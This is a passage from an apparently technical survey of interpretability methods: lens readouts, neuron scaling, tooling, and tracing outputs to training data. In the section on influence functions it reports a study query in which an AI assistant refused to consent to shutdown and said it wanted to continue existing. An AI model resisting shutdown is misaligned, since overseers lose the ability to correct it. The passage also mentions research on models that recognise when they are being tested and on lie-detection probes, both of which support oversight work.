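The Jacobian on a single prompt reflects both what a state generally means and how the model uses it in that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general meaning, which is why the list can contain words that the model never writes.

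### Changing an intermediate step

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. The lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can swap two concepts. For example, if the state has a strength of 3 in the "spider" direction and 0.5 in the "ant" direction, the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" and "ant" at every position, the model answered "6".

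They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and it counts against the objection that the "ant" direction already contains some "6".

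The lens can also show the order of several steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 has to calculate 21, then 42, then 49. At the final position, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% further on, and 49 only at the end. Patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation.

In another experiment, the model chose a rhyme several tokens before writing it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. An explanation of "coming" based only on the preceding words would miss the influence of the planned rhyme.

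### Noise from averaging

The average in the J-lens gives every pair of positions equal weight, although in most pairs the earlier position has little influence on the later one. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total effect in Qwen3-8B. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, and reflect the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones.

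They rebuilt the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the strongest effects. To compare the versions, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which a relevant unstated concept was among the top ten words. The average count over six kinds of task rose from 18.71 to 22.14. The count didn't rise for questions with a middle step, like the one about the spider, and keeping only 1% of pairs made the average worse than before.

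In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary and say that the new lens shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they do not withdraw the original findings.

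The J++ lens also includes a change from *R-lens*, which calculates the Jacobians using some of the rules from relevance patching. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. The layer at which a concept first appears depends on the lens as well as the model, so the J-lens result shows at best that the model had identified Japan by layer 14.

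The lens may also work poorly on small models. In *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 and then 150 texts instead of about 1,000, but this may not fully explain the poor result, because Yan and colleagues got useful readouts from Qwen3-8B with 200.

### What the lens cannot show

Much of what a model computes never appears in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked only for the next word, the model chose the right tense without "past" appearing in the readouts. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. Subject–verb agreement may be equally automatic, in which case the lens would show nothing like "singular" in the athlete sentence even though the model uses that information.

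A word can also appear in a readout without affecting the output. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. Researchers should therefore test a readout with a swap or an ablation before treating it as part of an explanation.

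The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to concepts that span several tokens. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" still doesn't show how the model relates them, and some readouts make no sense to a human reader.

The result can also depend on which words researchers look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens just before a model's response to predict whether the model would produce a marker of knowing it was being tested. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Anthropic's version of the readout scored a median of 0.531 across four sets of prompts. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, but the score on one set was still close to 0.5.

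The J-lens also doesn't show how a concept got into a hidden state. If swapping "spider" for another concept at one layer changes the number of legs in the model's answer, a researcher still has to patch heads and neurons in earlier layers to find out which ones produced "spider" from "spins webs".

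## Moving to larger models: what gets harder, and what equipment it takes

Researchers developed most of these methods on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, while the largest open models have about a trillion. People who call large models harder to trace may mean that the models have more parts, that each output uses more parts, or that each part is harder to understand. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if a model had ten times as many neurons but each output still depended on only 200 of them, finding those neurons would take longer, but the explanation would be the same size.

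Larger models certainly have more parts. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million parameters, has about 37,000 MLP neurons at each position, and the largest, with 27 billion, has about 1.3 million. The evidence for the other two claims is less clear.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which every token passes through the whole of each MLP, and six were mixture-of-experts models. As in Goodfire's study, inneratom-ai kept only the most strongly activated neurons on for each token. It looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%.

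In Gemma 3, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has more layers than the smallest (62 versus 18), but the average number needed per layer also grew, from about 780 to 4,600.

The share fell and the number rose in all four dense families.

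| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Factors other than size also affect how many neurons a model needs, since the two-billion-parameter Granite model needs more than the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. The test also gets stricter as models improve, because the 2.9% limit is a share of each model's own loss. A loss of 3.5 is allowed to rise by about 0.10, but a 2.0 loss by only 0.06. This stricter limit may account for some of the increase in neurons needed.

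These counts are much larger than the number of neurons in a useful explanation because they measure what a model needs to preserve its predictions in general, not just its choice between two particular words. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to preserve the preference for "does" over "do", while the OLMo and Granite models of similar size needed more than 100,000 to preserve their predictions in general. Repeating the subject-verb agreement test on every size of Gemma 3 would show whether explaining a single word choice also takes more neurons in larger models.

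The mixture-of-experts results are harder to interpret. The study counts neurons as a share of those in the experts that process a token, not of all the neurons in the model, so the share isn't directly comparable with a dense model's. The share also depends on whether the count includes experts that process every token, as the recount of Goodfire's model showed. Of the two Granite mixture-of-experts models in the study, with one and three billion parameters, the larger needed more neurons per token, but mostly because it has more layers.

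### An early test on 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the standard methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. An influential circuit study from the year before had used a version of GPT-2 about 600 times smaller. They chose multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Models from the same family with one and seven billion parameters picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the largest did so 68% of the time. Some behaviour can therefore be traced only in a large model.

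Lieberum and colleagues succeeded in finding the important components in Chinchilla. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 components at the last position. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the right letter's score compared with the average for all four letters. Of these components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied those 45 components' outputs from a run on one question into a run on another, the model usually gave the first question's answer.

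They also traced part of the route backwards. Some heads carried information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Others, which they called correct letter heads, used this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its score.

It was harder to work out exactly what the correct letter heads represented. Their queries and keys have 128 numbers each, but a version compressed to three numbers worked just as well on ordinary questions. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these numbers represented an answer's place in the list, such as "second item". To test this, they replaced A to D with random letters, such as O, E, B and P. The compressed heads then recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the original heads seemed to represent both the place in the list and the specific letters. The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why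 the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

This is good evidence that direct effects and patching work on a large model, at least for whole heads and MLP layers. But Lieberum and colleagues didn't compare the heads with similar ones in a small model, so the study doesn't show that the model's size made its heads hard to understand. They call the manual work very labour-intensive and had to redesign their code extensively for a model of this size.

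### Whether larger models have clearer parts

Evidence from image models suggests that scale doesn't make a model's units easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports more than 130,000 human responses in tests of 767 units from nine models. Neither a larger model nor a larger training dataset helped. None of the models did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old, and the newest ones seemed to do worse.

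For language models, design may matter more than size. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in mixture-of-experts models were less polysemantic than those in dense models. The difference was larger in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. But inneratom-ai found in two models that the router's sorting of tokens can make neurons look more selective than they are.

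Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the stronger claim that concepts become easier to separate as models grow. The claim is about models that Guide Labs builds to be interpretable, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that they scale well. Its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has an extra module between the last layer and the calculation of the token scores. The module divides the final state into known concepts from a list of more than 33,000, other concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder. The contributions of these parts add up exactly to each token's score.

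Guide Labs trained models over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. With more compute, the models identified known concepts more accurately, kept them more separate from unlabelled concepts, and relied less on the remainder. The directions representing concepts also matched their labels more closely. The extra module made the models slightly worse at predicting text, but this effect didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

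We can learn little from these results about models such as Llama, because Guide Labs trained its models specifically to represent the labelled concepts. The exact sum also covers only the last step of the calculation. It could show that a "plural" concept raised the score of "do", but not which attention heads moved that information from "athletes" to "like".

So there is good evidence that larger dense models need more neurons per token, but not that each neuron becomes harder to understand.

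### How much there is to store

Llama 3.1 8B normally uses two bytes for each number. Saving its internal state for one token therefore takes

*residual stream: 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes,*

*MLP neurons: 32 layers × 14,336 numbers × 2 bytes = 917,504 bytes.*

| | One token | A 1,000-token prompt | A billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 262 kilobytes | 262 megabytes | 262 terabytes |
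| MLP neurons | 0.92 megabytes | 0.92 gigabytes | 0.92 petabytes |

A laptop can easily store the activations for one prompt. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, produces about 15 times as much data per token, which is still manageable for a single prompt. Storage becomes a problem when researchers train sparse autoencoders or transcoders, which need activations from a very large amount of text. They can use the activations as the model produces them and then discard them, but then they have to run the model again for every new autoencoder.

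Google DeepMind has published figures for two large projects of this kind, *Gemma Scope* (2024) and *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Gemma Scope* provides more than 400 sparse autoencoders for models with two and nine billion parameters. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the nine-billion-parameter model, and the researchers saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. *Gemma Scope 2* covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 and required storing about 110 petabytes of data, enough to hold the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B for about 420 billion tokens. Its tools have more than a trillion parameters combined, while the largest model they help to explain has 27 billion.

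Cross-layer transcoders become especially large for models with many layers. Each feature needs a separate output pattern for its own layer and every later one, so the number of layer pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 270M has 171 such pairs, and Gemma 3 27B has 1,953. With 16,384 features starting in each layer, a cross-layer transcoder for the larger model would need about 172 billion parameters for its output patterns alone. Using a separate transcoder for each layer, with the same number of features, would take about 5.5 billion.

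In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced these costs by skipping calculations for inactive features, which made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also divided the transcoder's parameters among many chips and started training from the single-layer tools they already had. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. For every size of Gemma 3, they provide separate transcoders for each layer, plus a tool that finds features shared by four selected layers.

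Most researchers use transcoders that someone else has trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski list public ones for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, among others. The Qwen3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* each have 163,840 features. If nobody has trained transcoders for a model, researchers can still trace its neurons, which requires no second model. This is a strong practical reason to use neurons in very large models, even if they are harder to interpret.

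### What the software has to do

Programmers save or patch an activation with a hook, a small function that runs whenever the calculation reaches a chosen point and can copy or change the numbers there. Gradient methods also need a backward pass, which software built for generating text quickly doesn't normally provide.

Hooks are more complicated when a model doesn't fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 such chips. Developers can put different layers on different chips, or divide each layer among several chips. When they divide a layer, each chip usually computes only some of its neurons and heads. A hook on one chip then misses the neurons and heads on the other chips, so the software has to collect values from all of them.

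*vLLM-Lens*, an extension released in 2026 through a UK government code repository, shows how this works for the residual stream. When the chips finish a divided layer, they combine their results, so each has the same copy of the stream. The tool saves the stream from one chip to avoid duplicates, but makes any change on every chip so that the copies still match. It also has to track which prompt each token belongs to, because the underlying software processes several prompts together. Otherwise, a change meant for the athlete sentence could affect an unrelated prompt.

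The software should also save only what the experiment needs. For a 1,000-token prompt, the neuron activations of the 405-billion-parameter Llama take up 13.4 gigabytes. If the researcher only wants to know how a patch changes the logit difference, the computer running the model can calculate that number and discard the rest.

### Choosing a tool

TransformerLens is a long-established library for such experiments. Older versions reimplemented every type of model separately, so support for new models came slowly. The version described in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) instead adds hooks to the models' original code. It supports about 9,000 models across 48 architectures and uses the same hook names for all of them. When it was released in April 2026, it couldn't load a model across several chips, but later documentation includes an option for this.

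Results from different versions may not be directly comparable. By default, the old version adjusted a model's parameters on loading to make individual contributions easier to interpret, while the new one keeps the original values. An attention head's measured contribution can therefore differ even though the model makes the same predictions. A compatibility setting restores the old adjustments.

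The nnsight library gives researchers access to any activation, gradient or parameter in a model. It can run an experiment on a researcher's own computer or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a set of shared servers with models already loaded, so researchers don't have to load hundreds of gigabytes of parameters themselves. nnsight first turns the researcher's code into a list of operations to insert into the model's calculation (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025, *NNsight and NDIF*). The server then runs them across all the chips that hold the model and sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving. NDIF offers free access to several Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models.

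Researchers can build attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the edges between transcoder features, draws the graph, and lets them change features to test it. It supports models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but only if suitable transcoders exist. By default, it keeps at most 7,500 features and explains up to ten likely next tokens. It can move data from the graphics processor to ordinary memory or disk. A free online computer with 15 gigabytes of graphics memory is enough for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can also run it on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything, but there they can change features only in Gemma 2 2B.

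| Tool | Size of model | What researchers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Limited mainly by their own hardware | Heads, neurons and residual stream |
| nnsight with NDIF | Designed for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B | Any activation, gradient or parameter |
| vLLM-Lens | Up to a trillion parameters | Residual stream only, unless they add hooks |
| circuit-tracer | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Transcoder features and the links between them |
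| Neuronpedia | Selected models | Ready-made features and graphs in a browser |

vLLM-Lens is the best choice when speed and model size matter more than detail. On a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's residual stream while generating 1,000 answers was 8.1 times as fast as with a standard library and 44.8 times as fast as with TransformerLens. Its developers ran these tests on the same computers they had used to tune it, and a newer version of nnsight matched its speed in a preliminary test on one chip. They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. This took less than four and a half minutes on 16 chips.

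That test shows that researchers can monitor a trillion-parameter model, but not that they can trace its outputs, since probes don't identify causes. nnsight is the most suitable tool in the table for patching or ablation in models too large for circuit-tracer.

Most research still uses models much weaker than the leading ones. *NDIF*, a 2026 overview of these tools, reports a survey of 184 recent interpretability studies. The survey found a 40% gap between the models commonly analyzed and leading models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Lieberum and colleagues used. Better tools can narrow the gap with the best open models, but they can't give researchers access to the internals of a model whose owner keeps its parameters secret.

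### What outsiders can't do with closed models

Companies usually provide access to closed models through an interface that takes and returns text, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens. Outsiders can change or mask parts of the prompt, as Kang and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. They can also resample sentences in the model's reasoning if the interface shows that reasoning and lets users continue it from a chosen point. None of this shows which layers or attention heads were involved.

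Without access to the activations, outsiders can't patch or ablate parts of the model, calculate gradients, train transcoders, or draw an attribution graph. They also can't check a company's published explanation on the same model. For example, they can't repeat the swap of Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Arora and colleagues' results in Llama make Anthropic's explanation more plausible.

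A company could allow such experiments without releasing the model. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposes using nnsight to let researchers examine and change a model's activations while its parameters stay on the owner's servers. The company would have to limit what the experiments could return, because a researcher with unrestricted access could download the parameters. Even the activations might help a competitor copy the model.

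## Tracing an output to training examples

All the methods described so far take a model's parameters as given. Training produced those parameters, so a researcher may also want to know which training texts led the model to prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

Each batch of training text moves the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss on that batch, so

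*final parameters = starting parameters + change from batch 1 + change from batch 2 + …*

Later batches change the same parameters again, so no parameter's final value comes from any one example. Even a complete record of the changes wouldn't show what each example contributed, because every change depends on the earlier ones. For example, a sentence that illustrates grammatical agreement has little effect on a model that already handles agreement well, but it might have had a large effect at the start of training.

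### Leaving one example out

Researchers therefore ask how the output would change if they left one example out of the training data or included it twice.

The direct way to test whether a training example affected an output is to train the model again without that example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) treated each stretch of 512 tokens as one example in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. At that length, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 make about 29 billion examples, and testing them all would take 29 billion training runs. One run might not even show whether a single example mattered, because training involves some randomness, such as the order of the data, and its effect on the output can easily hide the effect of the example.

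### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Here, *L(z)* is the model's loss on example *z*, and *J* is the total loss on all the training examples.

1. Assume that training has reached a minimum of *J*. The gradient of *J* is then zero, because any small move that lowers the loss on some examples raises it equally on others.
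2. Reduce the weight of example *z* from 1 to 1 − ε. The gradient of the new total, at the old parameters, is −ε∇*L(z)*. This isn't zero, so the minimum has moved.
3. Find the new minimum. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, or curvature matrix. It records how quickly the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter moves. The gradient returns to zero when *H*Δ = ε∇*L(z)*, so Δ = ε*H*⁻¹∇*L(z)*.
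4. Calculate what this move does to the output, *f*, such as the logit difference between "does" and "do". Multiply the gradient of *f* by Δ, parameter by parameter, and add up the results.

Setting ε to 1 removes the example entirely:

*change in output without z ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).*

Adding a second copy of *z* reverses the sign. The formula gives a large result when the example and the output depend on the same parameters. The inverse of the curvature matrix accounts for the rest of the training data. Where the total loss curves steeply, many other examples constrain the parameters, so removing one example hardly changes them.

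Duplicates show how misleading the answer can be. Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, which is also its output. Two identical examples each have a loss of ½(*w* − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and the rest of the data pulls *w* weakly towards zero:

*total loss = 0.05w² + ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 1)².*

The minimum is at *w* = 2/2.1 = 0.952. There, each copy has a gradient of −0.048 and the curvature is 2.1, so the formula gives −0.048/2.1 = −0.023 for leaving one copy out.

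| Copies left out | Estimated change in output | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| Both | −0.045 | −0.952 |

Suppose two training passages both state when a bridge opened, and together they are responsible for a model's entire output about the date. Each passage looks unimportant by itself because the model can still learn the date from the other. Estimates of a single passage's influence have this problem, and so does exact retraining if it removes only one of the two.

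### Making the curvature matrix manageable

Real training doesn't satisfy the assumption in the first step. Developers usually stop before the loss reaches a minimum, and large networks have directions in which the loss is flat, so *H* has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced *H* with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and added a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

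This also changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates how the parameters would respond to an example if they had to stay near their current values and keep the model's other predictions nearly the same. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls the standard method "a local reweighting analysis". Grosse and colleagues expected the method to miss larger effects of training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

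The matrix is also far too big to store. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10^18 entries. At two bytes each, they would take up two exabytes, about 18 times the storage that *Gemma Scope 2* required.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks the matrix in two steps. First, it leaves out the curvature between different weight matrices, leaving one block for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weights connecting the residual stream's 4,096 numbers to one layer's 14,336 neurons form a matrix of 58.7 million parameters, so its block would still have about 3.4 quadrillion entries.

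The second step uses the fact that, at a single position, the gradient for a weight is the product of the activation entering the weight and the signal that the backward pass returns to the weight's output. K-FAC assumes that these two numbers are statistically independent, so it can replace the block with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for the activations and a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix for the signals. Together the matrices have 222 million entries, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole block.

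Activations and signals aren't independent. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the main directions found in the two tables but measures the curvature along each combination of directions separately. This adds 58.7 million numbers for the example matrix. Inverting the result only requires dividing by each measured curvature plus the small constant. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. Accuracy here means closeness to the local response described above, not to the result of retraining.

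The remaining difficulty is computing the gradient of every training example, which for a full training set takes about as much computation as training the model. One shortcut is to compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer, but this misses examples that are related only in meaning. Another is to compress the gradients of hundreds of outputs so that they fit in memory together, then compare each training gradient with all of them at once. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their results, which was still only a fraction of the training data.

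### What Grosse and colleagues found

The 2023 study covered four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had stopped at about 300 million.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But each sequence had little effect by itself. An influence score of 1 means that another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight outputs charted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which is about an 11% increase in probability.

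Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study, concludes that the models did not seem to be reciting individual examples. Low scores alone are weak evidence for this, because each copy of a passage that occurs thousands of times would also score low. The variety among the top sequences is stronger evidence, because if a model were reciting a passage, near-copies of it should fill the list.

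Influential examples also became more conceptual as the models grew. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. The 810-million-parameter model's top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is about to part from the crew. Another was about a man close to dying of thirst.

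When the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the original English sequences influenced the translations much more in larger models than in smaller ones. Word order still mattered a great deal. If an answer names George Washington as the first president, a text that names him only before it mentions the office would have almost no influence on that answer.

The researchers calculated influence only through the MLP parameters of pretrained models. Many of the answers, including the one about shutdown, came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The study therefore helps explain how a pretrained model became able to give such answers, but not why the assistant gave them.

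### Testing the scores by retraining

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature of the loss, fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

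More recent studies trained small models with and without selected data to find out what the scores detect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact. They then looked at test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For those items, the removed sentences should have high influence scores.

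To isolate the construction, they measured each training sentence's influence on a correct sentence, such as "There are few cars", and subtracted its influence on an incorrect version, such as "There are all cars", which serves the same purpose as the logit difference. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the top ten training sentences contained the construction for "there are" sentences. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple word search found them perfectly.

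Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten sentences mentioned only one part. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments ranked high because of an adjustment for gradient size, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

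These percentages may make the scores look worse than they are, because a sentence can teach a construction without containing it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this on 15 grammatical constructions, including agreement across a relative clause, as in the athlete sentence. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each construction, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that their filters did not count as examples of it, and retrained the models.

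In all 15 cases and all five models, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for one construction lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences weren't just generally useful text.

This is strong evidence that influence scores can identify a group of sentences that matter, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that the ranking within the group is right or that the top sentence explains any one output. Individual rankings may also be unstable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, EK-FAC and a new method that avoids the curvature matrix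 both did poorly, although the test searched only 400 examples.

The amount of computation required is still an obstacle. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of processor time on data-centre chips for models no larger than GPT-2 medium, and they scored samples of about five million sentences. They left out more exact methods such as MAGIC because those methods don't scale well to many outputs. *STRIDE* avoids calculations over all the parameters by learning changes to a model's activations that imitate the effect of retraining it on different subsets of the data.

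### Linking examples to internal units

EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, so an influence score is a sum of contributions from different layers. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread roughly evenly across layers on average. The lowest and highest layers tended to reflect exact wording, while the middle layers reflected broader themes. The layer contributions roughly locate what the model learned from an example, but they don't identify a head or neuron.

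Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced examples to single attention heads. They replaced the output in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head does its job, and used only that head's parameters:

*influence on a head ∝ ∇(head's performance) · H(head)⁻¹∇L(z).*

The study mainly examined induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "B". The most influential training examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. In models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, removing up to 10% of the examples, chosen by influence, delayed the formation of these heads. Repeating those examples sped it up, while removing or repeating random examples had little effect.

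The heads eventually reached similar strength in either case. The chosen examples affected how quickly the heads formed, but ordinary text was enough to produce them. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with one and seven billion parameters but didn't have the resources to check those results by retraining.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, traced training data to directions in a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoder features, instead of to individual test examples. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used features to study why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses some requests. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the model's tendency to refuse:

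*predicted tendency to refuse = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₇₅ × feature 75.*

They then took a single training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples, starting from the same model each time, and calculated how each step would change the weights in the formula. An example could affect these weights by changing how strongly the features responded to requests or how readily the model refused.

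Many examples had their largest effect on a feature they weren't meant to change. Leaving such examples out improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full set, which suggests that the method can pick out unhelpful training data. However, the formula is a poor model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. A link between an example and one of the formula's weights is therefore only a clue to what happened inside the model.

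For the athlete sentence, a researcher could first find the neurons that support "does", then calculate which training examples most affected how those neurons respond to singular and plural subjects. This would link the output to training examples through the neurons, but Chen and colleagues' retraining tests covered only two types of attention head, not neurons.

### Searching for matching text

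A much faster way to connect an output to the training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops these models, publishes their training data, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model.

OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the passages that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. The process took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

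When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found training documents with the same words. The model may have learned the fact from one of them, from thousands of differently worded texts, or from both. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output.

The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks the match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Barez and colleagues point out that for translation, poetry and reasoning, matching passages don't explain how a model combined what it had learned.

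| Method | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | What would the model do without these examples? | A new training run for each test |
| Influence functions | How would the output shift if an example counted slightly more or less? | The model, its training data and an approximation of the curvature |
| Mechanistic data attribution | Which examples strengthened or weakened this unit? | The same, plus a unit whose job is already known |
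| Text matching | Where do these words occur in the training data? | The training data and an index |

Text matching is a good first step when an answer contains a quotation or an unusual phrase, but it can't help much with "does", which occurs in an enormous number of documents. For that word, it is more useful to ask which kinds of sentences the model learned agreement from. The most convincing test is to remove a group of those sentences and retrain, as Dai and colleagues did, but this is practical only for small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, outsiders can't even search the full training data, because Meta hasn't published it.

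## Checking an explanation and deciding whether it is good enough

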